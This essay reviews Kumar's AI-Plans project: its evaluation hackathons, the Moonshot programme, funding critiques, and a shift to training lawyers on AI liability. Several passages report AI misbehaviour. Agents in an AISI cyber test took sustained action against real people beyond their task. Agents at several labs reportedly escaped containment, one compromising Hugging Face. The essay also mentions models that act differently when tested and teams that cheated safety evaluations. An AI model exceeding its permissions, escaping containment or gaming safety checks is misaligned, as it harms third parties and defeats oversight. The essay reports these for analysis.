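An essay on the EA Forum gives the kind of explanation the reader wanted. It argues that companies that expect AI to solve alignment for them are admitting they can't solve it themselves. They don't know how hard the problem is, they are relying on a method nobody has ever used, and failure could kill everyone. The essay also gives the best defence of the companies, which is that if one of them held back, a rival might build superintelligence with even worse techniques.

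Kumar could have given more consideration to the companies' plan to hand alignment work to a weaker AI. A company first has to check that this AI is trustworthy, but the check only has to work against that AI, not a superintelligence. Robust evaluations might therefore be more useful for this plan, which Kumar rejects, than for Kumar's own, as long as the weaker AI can do the rest of the work.

### Do capability evaluations do harm?

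Kumar thinks public capability evaluations are both useless for alignment and harmful, and wrote that making one "reduces all of our lifespans". They argue that any evaluation shows which algorithms do better at what it measures. Intelligence seems to generalise, so an algorithm that does better on very hard problems will probably be better at much else. Benchmarks such as FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam therefore help companies decide where to use their computing power. Kumar answers anyone who says that nobody knows what helps alignment by arguing that uncertainty doesn't make every kind of work equally likely to help.

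That answer is sound, but it doesn't establish how much harm a benchmark does. Kumar gave no example of a company choosing an algorithm because of a public benchmark. Companies can also write private tests, so the harm from a public benchmark depends on how much it adds to them.

The best argument for capability evaluations is that governments need them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 systems, in areas including cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, and argues that policymakers and the public need to understand how fast AI is developing. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, presents the results as data for decision makers. Without such tests, officials would rely more on what companies tell them. Kumar wants voters and governments to act on the danger from AI, and they are more likely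 to do so if they have evidence of what AI can do.

AISI's work also helps companies improve their safeguards, according to the *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. The announcement's example is that the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. But that was a test of safeguards, so it doesn't justify a public maths benchmark. Kumar's argument is strongest against public tests of general ability and much weaker against tests of dangerous abilities where a government keeps the questions private, since a company can't easily use those to choose between algorithms.

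Capability tests can also do harm that Kumar's argument leaves out. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, beyond what their task allowed. AISI had given the agents internet access to mimic a real attacker's tools. AISI explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs evaluations. By October it could resume most of its testing. AISI now cites the incident as evidence that AI systems don't always behave as their developers intend, so a test of capabilities also produced information about alignment.

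Kumar's reasoning could count against the meta plan too. A post-training method that reliably gives a model whatever preferences its trainers choose would also help companies make better products. Kumar makes a similar objection to AI control, which is research on using AI safely even if it is misaligned. They think this research would make misaligned AI more profitable. They have not explained why better post-training would be different.

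### The hackathons and the Moonshot programme

AI-Plans held its first alignment evaluations hackathon in January 2025 and a second that spring. Each lasted a week and had more than 150 sign-ups. The easiest result to trace is AbliterationBench, because a team from the January event published its code on GitHub. Kumar calls it one of the first interpretability-based evaluations of language models, which would mean it uses more than a model's outputs. The team included a researcher at JPMorgan Chase, someone with a PhD in AI and a high-school student. A workshop at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, accepted work by one of the hackathon teams.

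Other results are harder to assess. In a recruiting notice, Kumar claims that one team discovered that language models are "maximizers", and that another found how to cheat every safety evaluation that relies on an API, the connection through which outside software uses a model. The notice cites no paper for either claim. In letters to universities, AI-Plans made the second claim only about evaluations that existed before January 2025. The notice also describes two in-house teams whose work matches the first two stages of the meta plan. One was trying to cheat hundreds of safety evaluations, and the other was finding out which post-training methods get the intended values into a model.

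The Moonshot Alignment Program of summer 2025 was meant to tackle the hard part of alignment directly. Participants could work on the theory of agent foundations, new AI designs based on that theory, designs based on how the brain handles moral choices, better ways to train models from preferences, or an idea of their own. Over five weeks, teams were to design experiments that could prove their ideas wrong, build and test their methods, attack their own evaluations, and write up the results. Money was hard to raise, and eleven volunteers organised the program. 298 people applied.

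In a planning document, AI-Plans estimated that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on the hard part, so two new teams of five would add about 10%. That figure measures effort, and a new team may achieve nothing. The document also says the programme is better than its rivals because participants would have research guides, so a shortage of mentors would not limit it. But the letters to universities said the number of mentors did limit places.

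Kumar later wrote that they had "messed things up a lot". They had announced the programme too late and set the start date too early. The guides took far more reading and maths than they had expected, even for more technical colleagues, and this delayed the start. Kumar had also promised personal feedback to the first 300 applicants, thinking others could write it, but found that nobody else had the time, interest and understanding of alignment research to do so. A teammate wrote software to rank applicants from pairwise comparisons, using the same kind of formula that developers use for reward models. Fixing it took days, and reviewing the applications by hand was faster.

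Kumar describes how they ran the programme but doesn't say whether any team made progress on the hard part. For the next programme, they planned to promise feedback to only 50 applicants, allow at least three months for preparation, start the guides as simple reading lists, and ask experienced researchers for help much earlier. They also brought in a more technical colleague, who they said was pointing out many flaws in their ideas.

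## Funding, forecasts and the turn to lawyers

Money for the Moonshot programme was hard to raise, and Kumar thinks this is partly because safety funders choose badly. In a quick take addressed to funders, Kumar argued that big names sway many grants, and that the same people keep getting money, or recommendations from the same people, so few newcomers get to try their ideas. Kumar wanted funders to make applications anonymous, ask applicants for specific, easily falsifiable predictions about the good their work would do, and then check whether those predictions came true.

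Kumar has also made the much stronger claim that the average safety funder does more to speed up AI capabilities than to make AI safe, partly by looking for credentials and in-group status. When a reader asked whether the "average" funder was a private donor, a large foundation or something else, Kumar said it was an average of them all. Kumar gave no figures for either claim. The milder claim would be fairly easy to test by counting how many grants go to first-time applicants and comparing their results with those of established grantees.

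Kumar has a personal stake in how AI safety work is funded. Their Manifund profile shows no new donation for almost three years, and they say they earned more in about three months at a call centre than in over two years of safety work. Kumar preferred applying to venture capitalists, who asked how the project would make money and what proof there was. Kumar thought safety funders also wanted to hear a particular kind of language but acted as if they didn't. When someone asked what that language was, Kumar guessed it was a mixture of LessWrong, effective altruism and venture-capital talk, and said they would write better applications if they knew. An applicant who doesn't know why they were rejected can't easily tell whether they used the wrong language or made a weak proposal.

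AI-Plans has followed Kumar's advice only in part. It hid entrants' names from the Critique-a-Thon judges so that critiques would be judged "on merit alone", according to its funding request, *AI-Plans.com*. But the same request lists its advisers' posts and doctorates. On the later project page, also called *AI-Plans.com*, the site offers newcomers "credentials" in the form of badges and a place on a leaderboard. For one hackathon, Kumar wanted judges who ideally had several influential papers or a research job at a significant lab. Credentials save time when nobody can check the work, and funders use them for the same reason.

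### Track records and rewards after the fact

One reader gave a good reply to both of Kumar's remedies. An applicant's track record is important evidence, and anonymity would hide it. If the record includes a paper the funder has already read, removing the names does nothing. The reader thought a funder deciding whether to fund a group for the next few years should expect work similar to what it did in the last few. A group with no comparable record is harder to judge, but the funder has no reason to trust its predictions either.

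The reader also worried about people who predict that they will do A and then realise that B would be better. If the funder trusts their judgement, it shouldn't make changing course even slightly harder, since it is already hard. If the funder only wants A, such as a database of safety papers, the two sides can agree a contract to build it.

Kumar's own fundraising shows another problem with predictions. When they sought money for the programme that became Moonshot, they were confident of getting more than 200 sign-ups, including over 50 talented people working on the hard part of alignment. The programme received 298 applications, consistent with the first prediction. Sign-ups are easy to count but are weak evidence of progress on alignment, and people could argue for years over whether 50 talented participants had made any. If a funder insists on easily falsifiable predictions, applicants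 will therefore tend to predict attendance rather than progress.

Kumar has since come to favour retroactive funding. If someone achieves something with almost no money, and a donor would have funded it had they known it would work, the donor should pay afterwards to encourage more such work. This answers most of the reader's objections, because the donor judges actual results and nobody has to stick to a prediction. Kumar also thinks retroactive funding is easier to make anonymous, except where the work has made someone famous.

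Rewarding projects after they succeed does little for people without savings, though. Suppose a project costs $10,000 and has a one in four chance of producing something that donors would reward. The reward must be $40,000 for such projects to break even on average, and three in four teams would still lose their $10,000. Someone could advance the money in return for a share of the reward, but they would have to guess which teams will succeed, and would probably look at track records. Donors would also have to agree on what counts as a success, and the Critique-a-Thon judges could not agree on that even when assessing a few pages of criticism.

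Kumar once wrote that "prestige maxing" was killing the field, meaning that programmes were recruiting people who look impressive over people likely to solve alignment. They later thought this might be happening less than they had believed. They decided the larger problem was that organisations don't boast enough about their unusual recruits who do well, and that useful programmes open to people without prestige are bad at publicising themselves. Kumar had made a similar criticism of AI-Plans.

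### Forecasts

Kumar also objects to people who want others to act on a forecast but don't share the evidence behind it. In Kumar's view, the reasoning is often by far the most useful part of an analysis. A forecaster who keeps it private can rely on hunches that are roughly right, but everyone else then depends on the forecaster. Kumar suspects that many forecasters have no particular action in mind and treat forecasting as a "high status hobby".

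Their main example is "AI 2027", a 2025 scenario that describes AI development month by month through an imaginary company, OpenBrain. In its entry for early 2026, several public models match or beat OpenBrain's older Agent-0, and OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-1. Kumar opened the note attached to this passage, hoping for a source, but found only an explanation that the writers expected more frequent releases and had left out the minor ones. Kumar compared this with a Goldman Sachs report that makes about two predictions on its first page, one of them that AI could eventually raise annual global GDP by 7%, and explains them over the other 20 or so pages. Readers can look up its sources and dispute how the bank used them. Kumar thought "AI 2027" relied much more on its writers' authority.

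A reader pointed out that almost all of the reasoning behind "AI 2027" was in its long supplements on computing power, security, timelines and takeoff speed. The security supplement, for example, estimates hacking ability from existing benchmarks. The reader conceded that another supplement, on what goals the AIs would have, was closer to conjecture. They also suggested that the early 2026 passage came from seeing new models regularly overtake each other and the openly available DeepSeek R1 beat a slightly older model from Anthropic.

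The supplements answer the charge that the writers hid their reasoning. Kumar still has a point about presentation, because the reader had to work out the basis for that passage themselves. But "AI 2027" does better than the bank by the standard Kumar set for grant applicants. It dates the passage to "early 2026", so people can compare it with what happened once that date has passed, although they have to decide which real model corresponds to Agent-0. The bank gave only "eventually" as the timing for its 7%, so nobody can show that the figure was wrong.

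Kumar doesn't always meet the standard either. In another quick take, they asked why anyone was prioritising research "with such short timelines", since most likely nobody would solve alignment within two years. They wanted the field to put its money, time and talent into gaining more time first, through lobbying, supporting sympathetic candidates, and paying people to help enforce existing laws. Kumar meant this forecast to change what people do, but gave no evidence for the two-year figure. The forecast helps explain why AI-Plans turned to lawyers.

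### From drafting policy to suing AI companies

By early 2024, Kumar, writing as Iknownothing, already thought people in AI safety underestimated how useful liability and an established duty of care would be. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others, and someone who breaches it may have to pay for the damage. Kumar blamed the failure to build AI sensibly more on bad incentives than on a lack of intelligence, because building it recklessly was more profitable.

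The first Law-a-Thon, in early 2024, was mostly about policy rather than lawsuits. According to the announcement, *AI Law-a-Thon*, participants would spend the morning looking for technical breakthroughs that made new policies possible. For instance, if developers can make a model "unlearn" data, the law could give people a stronger right to have AI models forget them. Pairs would then debate a policy, as in the Critique-a-Thons, and write either a draft of it, up to five pages long, or a case against having such a policy. A commenter called this the wrong path, arguing that copying protected works and personal data into training sets already broke copyright and privacy law, and that the event would help AI companies keep growing.

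In December 2024 AI-Plans held a two-week contest on how to divide responsibility for harm among the people who build and use an AI system. *AI & Liability Ideathon* (2024) suggested some ideas that could have benefited developers. One was to compare a model's internals before and after extra training, so that a developer who could show it had met its duty of care might face less liability. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, was one of the speakers. The organisers planned to send the winning proposals to governments.

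The aim had changed by the Law-a-Thon of October 2025, which Kumar told safety researchers was a chance to cut the money going to OpenAI and other top companies by billions of dollars. Katalina, who works in the technology industry and brought in most of the lawyers, made a more modest case in *AI Safety Law-a-thon* (2025). She suspected that law firms advising on AI deals look mainly at intellectual property and privacy, and that the deals would face far more scrutiny if senior lawyers understood alignment. More than 45 lawyers signed up within about two days, but she still needed at least 40 technical researchers. A commenter with a legal background saw no reading list and feared the event would be a "nice social" that achieved little. Katalina replied that confirmed participants would get preparatory materials.

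The event page for AI-Plans' *AI Safety Law-a-Thon* lists 140 attendees and describes three challenges. Teams had to work out who pays when a system built by several companies discriminates against someone, prepare a countersuit against a large AI provider, and deal with a "non-replication trap", in which a customer modifies a provider's model and the modified version causes harm. A court tests the original model, sees no harm, and blames the customer. Such a test could easily miss a rare fault. If the original model fails once in every 10,000 answers, there is about a 90% chance (0.9999^1000) that 1,000 test questions will reveal no failures. Safety researchers know about faults like this, which a company's lawyer is probably unaware of.

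### Would the legal plan slow AI down?

Kumar set out the current plan in a notice seeking a co-founder. AI-Plans would make courses that teach companies' lawyers to get better contracts from AI companies and to sue them more effectively. Precedents from those lawsuits would make it harder for AI companies to raise money and pay for large training runs. The courses would also get customers to keep better logs of what their AI systems do, making it easier to catch "warning shots", failures that are alarming but not yet catastrophic. Kumar thought all this would also make governments more likely to shut the AI companies down.

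Lawyers want to know more about AI. The law firm Loeb & Loeb reports in *AI Contracting* (2026) that speakers at its summit agreed a company can't easily negotiate the terms that matter if it doesn't understand what it is buying. But lawyers can already learn some of this elsewhere. The Association of Corporate Counsel's *Allocating AI Risk* (2026) is a recorded session on negotiating with AI vendors, free to members and $80 for others. AI-Plans would have to offer what such training lacks, probably an account of how models fail.

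Knowledge may not produce tougher contracts. Loeb & Loeb also report that AI providers are increasingly wary of taking on risk, and that legal arguments don't always persuade them. The size of the deal, the value of the relationship and good timing help customers more. Kumar concedes that OpenAI seems to negotiate very rarely, and hopes customers will go to a provider that accepts more liability or find that they don't need AI. Kumar recalls a senior person at a rail company asking whether an AI agent could copy customer records into a spreadsheet, which ordinary software can do. A course that talked companies out of such purchases would cost AI providers some revenue without a lawsuit.

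Kumar says that customers who sign an enterprise contract with OpenAI take on almost all the liability, but he quotes no clause. The AI-Plans event page makes a weaker claim, that large providers' standard agreements "usually" push most liability onto customers. That fits general practice in software, which developers sell "as-is" while disclaiming all liability, according to Hyperdimensional's newsletter essay *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. But general practice doesn't establish that OpenAI's customers bear "almost all" the liability. Their share depends on which losses the company promises to cover and on any cap on damages. For example, if a customer paid $2 million a year, the contract limited damages to one year's fees, and a faulty model cost the customer $30 million, the customer would bear $28 million of that even if it won its claim.

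Lawsuits outside a contract are also difficult, because most of the law on compensating injuries deals with harm in the physical world, as Hyperdimensional explains. Lawyers have struggled to prove software developers negligent because nobody can say what standard of care applies to them. This gives some support to Kumar's early comment. If courts or legislators settled what care an AI developer owes, both customers and strangers would find it easier to sue.

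Some companies are suing without help from AI-Plans. The insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI on 4 March 2026 to recover the legal costs of successfully defending two lawsuits, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies*. The person suing Nippon had relied on ChatGPT for legal advice and documents. Nippon accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, interfering with a contract and abusing the legal process. The contract is the settlement of an earlier case, which the user had asked ChatGPT how to escape, so the claim doesn't depend on what OpenAI's customers sign.

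Nippon is seeking $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. AI companies would have to lose about 97 such cases in full to pay out $1 billion, and Kumar spoke of billions. A precedent could matter more than the money, but a win for OpenAI would make later claims harder. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg calls liability for AI an open question in its note on the case, *Lawsuit Alleges AI Chatbot Engages in Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2026). In *AI on Trial* (2026), the Association of Corporate Counsel warned its members that claimants' lawyers were already preparing cases against companies that use AI. That gives these customers of AI companies a reason to want better terms, but it also means that they may have to pay instead of the AI companies.

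The step from lawsuits to fewer training runs is the weakest. Investors may well demand better terms from a company that faces large claims, but Kumar doesn't estimate how large the claims would have to be. Companies could also respond without training fewer models, by raising prices, buying insurance or keeping their riskiest models in-house, where no customer can sue over them. Kumar expects a provider that accepts more liability to spend more on safety. That would be welcome, but it might also make AI easier to sell, and Kumar opposes research on AI control partly for that reason.

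Better logs could help whether or not anyone wins in court. But the serious incidents of summer 2026 did not come from ordinary customers' use of AI. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI as having announced that their agents had escaped containment. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Customers' logs would not record what happens inside a developer's own tests, although a victim's records might show the damage. The threat of lawsuits could also discourage logging, because a company's opponents can demand its logs as evidence, and a cautious lawyer might advise keeping fewer.

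One reader of Kumar's invitation doubted that safety researchers had much to offer lawyers, because researchers worry mostly about extinction and it makes little sense to discuss legal liability for that. This seems too pessimistic about what researchers can offer. The October event dealt with models that learn the wrong goal or behave differently when they recognise a test, and safety researchers study both. The point about liability is harder to answer, since after an extinction there would be no court and nobody to compensate. Even in a lesser disaster, a company worth $500 billion can't pay more than about $500 billion, so its shareholders would lose about the same amount whether the damage was $1 trillion or $10 trillion. Liability might still make companies careful about smaller accidents with the same causes, which is the most that Kumar can reasonably hope for from his plan.

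### AI-Plans in late 2026

The co-founder notice, which seems to date from 2026, is the clearest account of what AI-Plans now does. The organisation mainly runs the courses for lawyers and occasionally does alignment research, which Kumar calls "a much lower priority". In December 2026, Kumar's Manifund profile still listed the older aim of organising the field and finding a way to recognise bad ideas.

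The notice offers $200 to anyone who recommends someone Kumar then works with happily for two weeks. It doesn't name any course that lawyers can already take or any company that has changed a contract. If a new co-founder has an idea that Kumar agrees is more likely than this plan to prevent a catastrophe, Kumar is "very happy to do that instead".
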